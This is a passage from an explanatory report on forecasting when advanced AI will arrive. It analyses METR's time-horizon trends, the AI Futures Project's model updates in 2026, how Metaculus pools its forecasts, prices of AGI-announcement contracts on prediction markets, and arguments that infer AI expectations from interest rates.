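Even a well-measured trend may be a trend in the wrong quantity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. For AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell in the easy stretch. A modeller who extends a line through those years to 2,000 hours assumes that later doublings will be as cheap. (Horizons nevertheless doubled faster after 2024, so on Fithian's scale the recent acceleration is all the more striking.)

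Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so apparent exponential improvement may reflect the measure rather than the AI. A change of units can leave a forecast date unchanged, provided the modeller converts both the trend and the threshold. But a straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so the modeller needs a reason to expect the line to stay straight on the chosen scale.

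### Will the trend continue?

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the reasoning models of 2024, which rely heavily on this kind of training. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and can no longer expand it so quickly.

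METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

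In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extending METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He writes that the length of real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would suggest. METR's and Naam's findings could both be correct if models are improving quickly at tasks with clear answers and slowly at other tasks. In that case, the choice of trend to extend depends on the milestone. METR's chart is a reasonable guide for forecasting benchmark results, but Naam's objection is a strong one for forecasts of AI replacing human researchers.

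### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, has built a more elaborate model. Its main variable is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in software. The model simulates how effective compute grows, including the speedup from AI that helps with AI research, and records when it reaches the level required for a milestone. Someone has to estimate that level for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

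The original version used METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo's required horizon of one year, or 2,000 working hours, is 10.7 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. At a steady 4 months per doubling, reaching it would take 43 months, until late 2029. That is more than a year after the mid-2028 median he gave in April.

Doublings that get faster can close the gap. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, 10.7 doublings take 27 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so on this assumption AI would pass every finite horizon within that time. The forecast then depends less on the required horizon and heavily on the rate of acceleration. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people disagree strongly about the acceleration, and that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds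 to an Automated Coder.

The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement. The authors prefer the one based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With no help from AI the uplift is 1, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

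This calculation depends less on the threshold than on today's uplift. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds under four months to the forecast. A METR study found a current uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.2 adds almost a year, and starting from 1.04 adds almost two. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic employees, the average reported uplift was 4, which may well be too high.

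The last method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. They then have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

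The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a weighted linear pool, so the combined forecast is narrower when the methods agree. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three methods, which feed into the same simulation. The authors concede that they may have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views.

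### What moved the dates in 2026

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

All these dates are for the Automated Coder. In April, Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, a slightly smaller change than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons, of which only the first was new evidence of progress. New models had continued the fast trend since 2024, METR's enlarged task suite showed a steeper trend than the old one, and the group had looked again at existing data.

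If the time horizon starts at 70 minutes and doubles at a steady pace, Kokotajlo's old inputs (a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required horizon of three years) imply a wait of 68 months, and his new ones (4 months and one year) imply 43. The shorter required horizon accounts for 6 months of this 25-month reduction if the doubling time is changed first and 9 if the required horizon is changed first, or about a quarter to a third. Doublings accelerate in the real model, so its split will differ. The published reasons don't mention Lifland shortening his required horizon, yet his median moved by a similar amount, which suggests that the faster trend was enough to shift a forecast by a year and a half.

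The definition of the Automated Coder stayed the same throughout. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon it required because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That impression was also evidence, though much harder to measure than a new point on METR's chart.

In their August forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the milestone could take if it doesn't come soon. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Their 10th percentiles are five months apart and their medians 26 months, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Both forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The two had not applied this assumption consistently before August, which could explain part of the change since April.

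A reader asked whether another year of data should narrow such ranges. The AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that a range could easily widen if progress disappointed, because the probability would then spread over more distant years. By the same logic, faster progress than expected tends to bring the median closer and narrow the range.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) switched to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had been the end of 2028. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial slowdown. The biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which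 the authors took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

They updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the estimate of 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. These futures were a small part of the original simulation, and their inputs had values that the authors had considered unlikely. The update also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. When they also required the acceleration to have been 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

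### The chance that the model is wrong

A simulation can vary its inputs thousands of times, but every run uses the same equations, so the range of its results leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate and economic models.

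The AI Futures authors largely accept the objection and adjust the model's output by judgement. An earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a milestone somewhat harder than the Automated Coder. Lifland forecast 2030 instead, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. In August he again moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less, because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, partly because events were running at about 75% of the pace in the project's AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports the same estimate.

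Halstead's adjustment is the easiest to put into numbers. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. He would have got the same answers by giving the model a 20% chance of being wrong and, in that case, giving the milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

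Other combinations would also work, but all of them have to put more probability on late dates than the model does.

Lifland and Halstead both allowed for model error by moving their forecasts later. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the model was already too slow in August, and their adjustments increased the error. Allowing for model error should usually add some probability to early dates as well as late ones, even though unknown obstacles are easier to imagine than unknown causes of faster progress, especially when the model already includes AI speeding up its own development.

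## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

A survey records what people thought on the day they answered. On Metaculus, anyone who registers can give a forecast and revise it at any time, so the published prediction for when a milestone will arrive can move within hours of a new AI system's release. Economists have used these revisions to classify model releases. Traders on prediction markets can react just as quickly, but they stake money on an outcome instead of stating a probability.

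### How Metaculus builds a curve

For a question about a date, Metaculus has each forecaster draw a whole distribution with sliders. The distribution can have up to five components, each with its own weight. Every component is a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the familiar one. If its centre is c and its scale is s, it gives arrival by date t a probability of

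1 ÷ [1 + e^(−(t − c)/s)],

and its middle half is about 2.2 × s wide. If the question has an open upper bound, forecasters can also leave some probability beyond the last date on the scale, which covers "never".

Nadia, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks that today's methods will probably lead to AGI soon, but that if they fail, AGI will take a long time. Her forecast gives 70% of the weight to a component centred on 2030 with a scale of 1.5 years, and 30% to one centred on 2045 with a scale of 6 years. Her quartiles are late 2028, early 2031 and mid-2036. A reader couldn't tell from those three dates alone that she had two separate scenarios in mind.

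Metaculus then combines everyone's latest forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. On yes-or-no questions it takes a weighted median of the probabilities. On date questions it takes a weighted average of the curves, known as a linear pool. Under a formula Metaculus has used, the nth-oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,700 forecasts, the newest 55 would carry half of the total weight and the newest 100 would carry 72%. The published date therefore depends mainly on a small fraction of the forecasters counted beside it.

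Forecasters who haven't changed their minds can keep their weight in the combined forecast by submitting the same prediction again. Metaculus encourages this in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* because it should improve the combined forecast, but it doesn't affect a forecaster's own score. Sceptics who settled on a late date years ago and saw no reason to return would gradually lose influence.

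The forecasts are not independent. Forecasters can see the crowd's median and quartiles when they submit their own, as *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens so that early answers don't sway later ones, but its two main AGI questions opened in 2020, so that period has ended. Anyone who moves towards the crowd's forecast reduces the disagreement without adding any evidence.

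Metaculus displays the quartiles of the average curve, so the published range mixes individual forecasters' uncertainty with disagreement between them, as in any linear pool. Suppose forecasters with half of the weight give quartiles of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the rest give 2038, 2040 and 2042. If the two groups' curves barely overlap, Metaculus would show an interquartile range of 2028 to 2040, even though no forecaster's own range was wider than four years.

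### Two questions about AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize;
- get at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
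- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must be integrated enough to explain its answers, so four specialised programs in one package would not count.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets harder conditions. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car with suitable robotic hardware, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad academic exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Both questions ask when the system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the forecast dates may include time for somebody to run the tests.

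| Question | Shown in | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Width of middle half | Wait until median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | February 2025 | Dec 2025 | Oct 2027 | Mar 2032 | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Weakly general AI | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Weakly general AI | August 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | 4.4 years | 1.6 years |
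| First general AI | February 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 years | 5.1 years |
| First general AI | August 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 14.0 years | 6.9 years |
| First general AI | October 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 years | 7.6 years |

These dates are much earlier than those Metaculus forecasters used to give. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts under Metaculus' criteria shifted from about 50 years away to about five. More recently, the dates have moved in both directions. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, recorded a median of September 2032 for the first general AI. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions showed October 2032 for that milestone and 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI.

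Between February and July 2025, Metaculus' median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved by less than six months, but the interquartile range narrowed by almost two years. The 25th percentile moved by only three days, so nearly all of the narrowing came from forecasters giving up late dates. However, the interquartile range was 2.4 times as long as the wait until the median date in both months, so the crowd was no more certain relative to that wait.

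The forecast for the first general AI shows the same pattern in reverse. From February to October 2025, the median moved more than three years later and the middle half widened by five years, but its width stayed at about 2.2 times the wait until the median date. On both questions, most changes in width look like the curve stretching or shrinking while its shape hardly changes.

By July 2026 the median for weakly general AI was 16 months later than it had been in August 2025. That looks like growing scepticism, but part of the old forecast had simply expired. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and, if one draws a straight line between the quartiles, about 36% by late July. The milestone did not arrive in that time. Striking out the 36% and rescaling the rest moves the median to the old 68th percentile, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost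 a year earlier than that, so on balance the crowd had brought forward the dates that remained. (Statistical tests can show whether a crowd's revisions are larger than its new information justifies.)

### A median that improves while the range stays wide

The median forecast of a Metaculus crowd can come close to the true value without the crowd becoming visibly more certain. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus in 2022. Five of the questions asked for a number, such as how many mpox cases Canada would have by 1 July. The median of the pooled forecast moved towards the true number as the date approached, but the 80% range did not appear to shrink at the same rate.

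The pooled forecast even assigned probability to impossible outcomes. A week before the Canadian question closed, the forecast's 10th percentile was 38 cases, although Canada had already recorded 260 and the total could not fall. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that the website may have caused some of this. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, on which a curve that looks narrow can cover a huge range of case counts, and forecasters could not give an outcome zero probability. Metaculus' AGI forecasts have a small version of the same problem, since in August 2025 the crowd still put 0.1% on weakly general AI having arrived before March 2020.

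The sixth question was whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency. In the three weeks before it did, the median forecast stayed at 39% or 40%, and the middle 80% of forecasts ran from 15% to about 70%. As on LEAP's yes-or-no questions, that range measures only disagreement among forecasters.

### Dates from contracts with successive deadlines

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If nothing else affected prices, a contract trading at 30 cents would imply a 30% chance of the event. Contracts on the same event with different deadlines would then give points on a probability distribution over its date.

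Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists prices from Kalshi, an American prediction market. On 3 April 2026, a contract that paid if OpenAI announced AGI by the end of 2026 cost 15 cents. The same contract cost 26 cents with a deadline at the end of 2027 and 44 cents with one at the end of 2029. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 15% chance of an announcement in the rest of 2026, 11% in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, and 56% later or never. The 25th percentile is near the end of 2027. The median is after 2029, and may be "never", but it can't be determined from these contracts.

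Kalshi also sells contracts on whether any company will announce AGI. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) gives these prices for 28 March:

| Announcement before | Price | Change from the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 51 cents | |
| 1 July 2028 | 48 cents | −3 |
| 1 January 2029 | 56 cents | +8 |
| 1 January 2030 | 57 cents | +1 |
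| 1 January 2031 | 62 cents | +5 |

These prices cannot all be probabilities. An announcement before April is also an announcement before July, so the July contract should never be cheaper. A trader could buy the July contract for 48 cents and bet against the April one for 49 cents. The pair costs 97 cents and always pays at least $1. But the trader might have to wait two years for a profit of 3 cents, which is a return of about 1.5% a year before fees. Savings accounts can pay more than that.

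An analyst can repair the curve by pricing both contracts at their average, 49.5 cents. This puts the median in the second half of 2028, but the probabilities for individual years are still hard to believe. The prices imply only a 1% probability for 2029 and 5% for 2030. At another time, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed 64, 71 and 73 cents for the last three deadlines, which implies 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030. Each year's probability is the difference between two prices, so an error of a cent or two can be larger than the probability itself, even though it hardly affects either price.

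The contracts also pay out based on an announcement, not a capability. According to the rules Solflare reproduces, the company must explicitly say it has achieved AGI, and calling a system "AGI-level" doesn't count. A company could announce AGI early to attract investors, or build it and avoid the word. The market's median of 2028 and Metaculus' 2032 for the first general AI are therefore forecasts of different events and need not conflict.

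### From a price to a probability

The fair price of a contract depends on more than the chance that it pays:

price = discount factor × probability × relative value of money in that outcome.

The discount factor is what a dollar at the payment date is worth now. The relative value of money is what an extra dollar is worth to the trader if the event happens, divided by what it is worth on average over all outcomes.

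Oskar, an invented trader, sees a 60% chance that a company will announce AGI within four years. The contract pays at the end of that period, and he could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so his discount factor is 1 ÷ 1.04⁴ = 0.855. This alone lowers the contract's value from 60 cents to 51. He also expects to be richer if AGI arrives, and an extra dollar would then be worth only 80% as much to him as it would otherwise. On average a dollar is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, so its relative value if AGI arrives is 0.8 ÷ 0.88 = 0.91. The contract is worth

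0.855 × 0.60 × 0.91 = 47 cents.

Dividing that price by the discount factor gives 55%. This is the risk-neutral probability, which combines Oskar's belief with how much he would value money in that outcome. If he would instead lose his job to AGI and value a dollar 1.5 times as much, the contract would be worth 59 cents to him and the risk-neutral probability would be 69%, though his own probability would still be 60%. A contract on an event that would kill everyone is worth nothing to any buyer, however likely the event is.

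Locking up money also creates a range of prices at which a trader won't bet either way. The trader who bets on the event and the trader who bets against it together put up $1, and one of them receives $1 at the end. If neither earns interest in the meantime, both want a discount, and they can't both have one. Leaving aside the relative value of money, Oskar would bet on AGI only if the contract cost less than 51 cents, and against it only if it cost more than 66 cents. Some exchanges pay interest on open bets, which narrows this range.

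The same arithmetic can keep long shots overpriced. For an event with a 2% chance of happening within four years, a trader like Oskar would pay up to 1.7 cents, but he would bet against it only if the price were above 16 cents. If enthusiasts push the price up to 10 cents, traders who think as he does have no reason to bet against it. Many bettors also overpay for long shots on events that are decided quickly, such as horse races, perhaps because they enjoy the chance of a large win or overestimate small probabilities.

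Lock-up matters much less for contracts close to their deadline. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* reports a price of 12 cents on Polymarket, another exchange, 211 days before the end of 2026. At 4% a year, waiting that long costs a little over 2 cents per dollar. The price is consistent with the 15 cents on Kalshi two months earlier. If an announcement is equally likely on every day, a 15% chance over 272 days becomes a 12% chance over 211, so the lower price need not reflect bad news about OpenAI.

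Transaction costs also make market prices less precise as estimates of probability. Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, showed a price of 48 cents for a bet that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 and 57 cents for a bet that it wouldn't. Betting against the announcement at 57 cents is equivalent to selling the first contract for 43 cents, so a trader who put the probability anywhere between 43% and 48% would not expect to profit from either bet. Exchange fees widen this range, though they can be tiny. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* records fees of $71 on $78,000 of trades in the Polymarket contract.

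A total of 504 traders made those trades, averaging about $155 each, and only about $9,000 was available to trade against. One person with a few thousand dollars could therefore move the price noticeably. People bet far more on nearer events. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. He also describes companies' efforts to stop employees from betting with confidential information. A few executives can decide whether and when to announce AGI, and Kalshi's rules bar anyone with such inside knowledge from trading, which makes the market fairer but, if the ban works, also keeps out the best-informed traders.

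Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened. The Polymarket contract's main source is OpenAI, but a consensus of credible news reports also counts. ClearMarket notes that the rules don't say which prevails if the two conflict. The contract uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and others can dispute it. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a clear announcement and, if there is none, a 3% chance that an ambiguous statement will count as one. The probability of a payment is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 12.7%, and more than a fifth of that comes from ambiguous statements.

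### Whose belief a price measures

Even without these costs, the market price need not equal the traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) considered traders who care only about expected profit and each stake a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. If the price is q, everyone who thinks the event is more likely than q bets their whole budget on it, and everyone who thinks it is less likely bets all of theirs against it.

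Each dollar bet on the event buys 1/q contracts, and each dollar bet against it buys 1/(1 − q). The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, so

share of traders above q ÷ q = share of traders below q ÷ (1 − q).

The two shares add up to 1, so the share above q must equal q. At a price of 9 cents, 9% of traders think the event has more than a 9% chance, and the other 91% think it has less.

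This only loosely constrains the average belief. The average is lowest, at q × q = q², if the optimists' beliefs are barely above q and everyone else's are zero. It is highest, at q × 1 + (1 − q) × q = 2q − q², if the optimists are certain and everyone else's beliefs are barely below q. A price of 9 cents is therefore compatible with a mean belief between 0.8% and 17.2%. For Kalshi's 57-cent price on an announcement by any company before 2030, the bounds are 32% and 82%.

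Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely bet everything on a small difference of opinion. They looked at traders who dislike risk, such as those whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. A trader of this kind with wealth y and belief p buys

y × (p − q) ÷ [q × (1 − q)]

contracts, and a negative answer means betting against the event. Purchases and sales balance when q is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is exactly the mean. With other common assumptions about how people treat risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price is usually close to the mean.

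The two theories can give quite different prices for the same beliefs. Suppose half of the traders think an event has a 40% chance and the other half think it has a 90% chance. Logarithmic traders with equal wealth would set a price of 65 cents, which matches the mean belief. Manski's traders would set it at 50 cents, because at that price half of them would bet on each side.

The traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model are more realistic in large markets, where people have enough at stake to be careful. Manski's assumption is harder to dismiss for the Polymarket contract, where activity averaged about $155 per trader, because someone who sets aside that much for fun may well bet all of it on one side. His bounds are still extreme cases, since they require most traders to hold exactly the beliefs that put the average furthest from the market price.

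On either theory, a price gives almost no information about how much traders disagree. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price is 50 cents when they all believe 50%, and also when half believe 10% and half believe 90%. Manski's condition determines how many traders have beliefs above the price, but not how far above it those beliefs are. Trading volume isn't a reliable measure of disagreement either, because heavy trading can come from strong disagreement or from a few rich traders who disagree slightly.

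If the market price for each deadline is close to the traders' mean belief, a distribution built from those prices is a linear pool, meaning an average of the traders' own distributions weighted by wealth. Its width, like that of the range on Metaculus, combines individual uncertainty with disagreement. Metaculus could separate the two with the law of total variance because it has every forecaster's distribution. An exchange lacks these individual distributions because it records only who bought what and at what price.

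## What asset prices and investment reveal about expected AI progress

Most investors never bet directly on AI. But anyone who lends money for 30 years has to take some view of what the world will be like when the borrower repays it, and that view affects the interest rate they will accept. For a loan with no risk of default or inflation, a standard equation gives the annual rate as

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

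Here ρ is impatience, the return people want for waiting, and δ is the annual chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to be repaid. Logarithmic growth in consumption, which is close to percentage growth when changes are small, has expected value g and standard deviation σ. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter.

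People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so they lend less and the rate rises by γg. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because a dollar is worth most in years that turn out badly, and people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution. If log growth is normally distributed with mean g and standard deviation σ, a dollar next year is worth on average e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²) times as much as a dollar today, so the two effects together add γg − ½γ²σ² to the rate.

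Petra, a hypothetical lender, has an impatience of 1% and a γ of 2. She sees a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe and expects growth of 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 2%. Her rate is 1 + 0.1 + 3 − 0.08 = 4.02%. If news about AI raises her standard deviation to 6%, the last term grows from 0.08 to 0.72 points and her rate falls by 0.64 points. If she also expected growth to be 0.32 points higher, her rate would return to 4.02%. An observer who saw only the rate would conclude that Petra had learned nothing, although both her expected growth and her uncertainty had risen.

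### The argument from low interest rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a version of this equation to ask whether markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that such AI would either push world economic growth above 30% a year, if it pursues human goals, or cause human extinction, if it does not. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save, since they expect to be very rich or dead soon. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore be high if investors expect transformative AI within the life of the bonds they hold.

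Long-term real interest rates were not high in 2021 and 2022. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors who recognized the error could make very large profits by betting that rates would rise.

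To estimate how high rates should be, they set impatience at 1% and γ at 1. They assumed growth of 1.8% before transformative AI and 30% afterwards, with a 15% chance that transformative AI causes extinction instead. With no prospect of transformative AI, their model gives a real rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much various forecasts add to the 30-year rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
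|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The rise in interest rates is close to the annual chance that transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within five years is about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years is about 6.7% a year. After a decade of 30% annual growth, people would consume almost 14 times as much as before, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. After extinction it would be worth nothing. So a bond is valuable to its owner mainly if transformative AI has not arrived, and lenders want compensation for the annual chance that it will. The kind of AI people expect therefore has little effect on rates in the model. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100% moves the 30-year rate from 5.8%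 to 6.3%.

In principle, interest rates at several maturities could indicate a probability distribution over arrival dates. Suppose Quentin sees a 3% chance of arrival every year, while Rosa sees none for 15 years and 6% a year after that. Both put the chance of arrival within 30 years at about 60% and would want roughly 3 percentage points of extra yield on a 30-year bond. On a ten-year bond, Quentin would still want 3 extra points, while Rosa would want none.

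Many things besides expectations about AI move interest rates. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only half a percentage point, too little to detect among movements of that size. If the model is right, low rates at the end of 2022 were strong evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years, but were consistent with investors giving it either a 10% chance by 2043 or no chance at all.

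### Whether growth really raises rates

Earlier studies found only a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that these studies measured real rates badly by subtracting a crude estimate of future inflation from ordinary bond rates. For their own estimates, they used inflation-linked bonds where possible. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond rates, using surveys that cover 89 countries and also ask about growth over the next ten years.

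In countries and years where expected economic growth was one percentage point higher, the rate on inflation-linked bonds was 0.60 points higher. In the larger sample it was only 0.19 points higher, perhaps because its data are noisier. When Chow and colleagues compared changes in growth forecasts with changes in rates, the average effect was 0.53 points for each point of growth, which would make γ about 0.5. If the same relationship held far outside the range of the data, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would still raise rates by about 15 points.

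Expected growth and interest rates are correlated in these data, but only loosely. No comparison of changes explained more than 10% of the variation in rates, and a correlation across countries doesn't prove that expected growth caused the differences in rates. The 2023 paper did not complete a causal test based on news about patents.

Evidence about extinction risk is thinner. Chow and colleagues found almost no studies of how it affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of people who learn something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment became available. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see. They provide little evidence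 about a disaster that leaves survivors, which should lower rates because people would save to prepare for it.

### Ways the argument could fail

If only the owners of a few companies get rich, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices reflect wealthy investors' preferences more than other people's, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave most of the economy unaffected.

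The link between expected growth and interest rates also depends on whether growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. People who care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours' would have just as much reason to save if everybody became ten times richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can include new products, and if a treatment for ageing might go on sale in 2045, people would want money then however rich they expected to be. Chow and colleagues accept that either case could break the link, though the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

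Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues think markets usually absorb public information quickly, but they acknowledge that nobody can test this separately from the equation. If transformative AI arrives while interest rates are low, either the investors or the equation could have been wrong. Halperin was still discussing why rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March.

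Share prices are harder to interpret. The company that builds transformative AI might not be listed, or a government might seize its profits. Faster growth also raises r, the rate investors use to discount future profits. Suppose there is no uncertainty and a company's dividends grow with the economy at rate g. Its shares are then worth about 1 ÷ (r − g) times the annual dividend. With an impatience of 2% and γ at 2, growth of 2% gives r = 6% and shares worth 25 times the dividend, while growth of 4% gives r = 10% and shares worth about 17 times the dividend. With γ below 1, the same increase in growth would raise the share price.

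### Bond yields around model releases

Because many other things affect the level of rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how rates change when AI companies release new models. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025. A September version found that yields fell around releases in 2023 and 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) gave the answer to the title's question as "No". A July 2026 revision covers more releases and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

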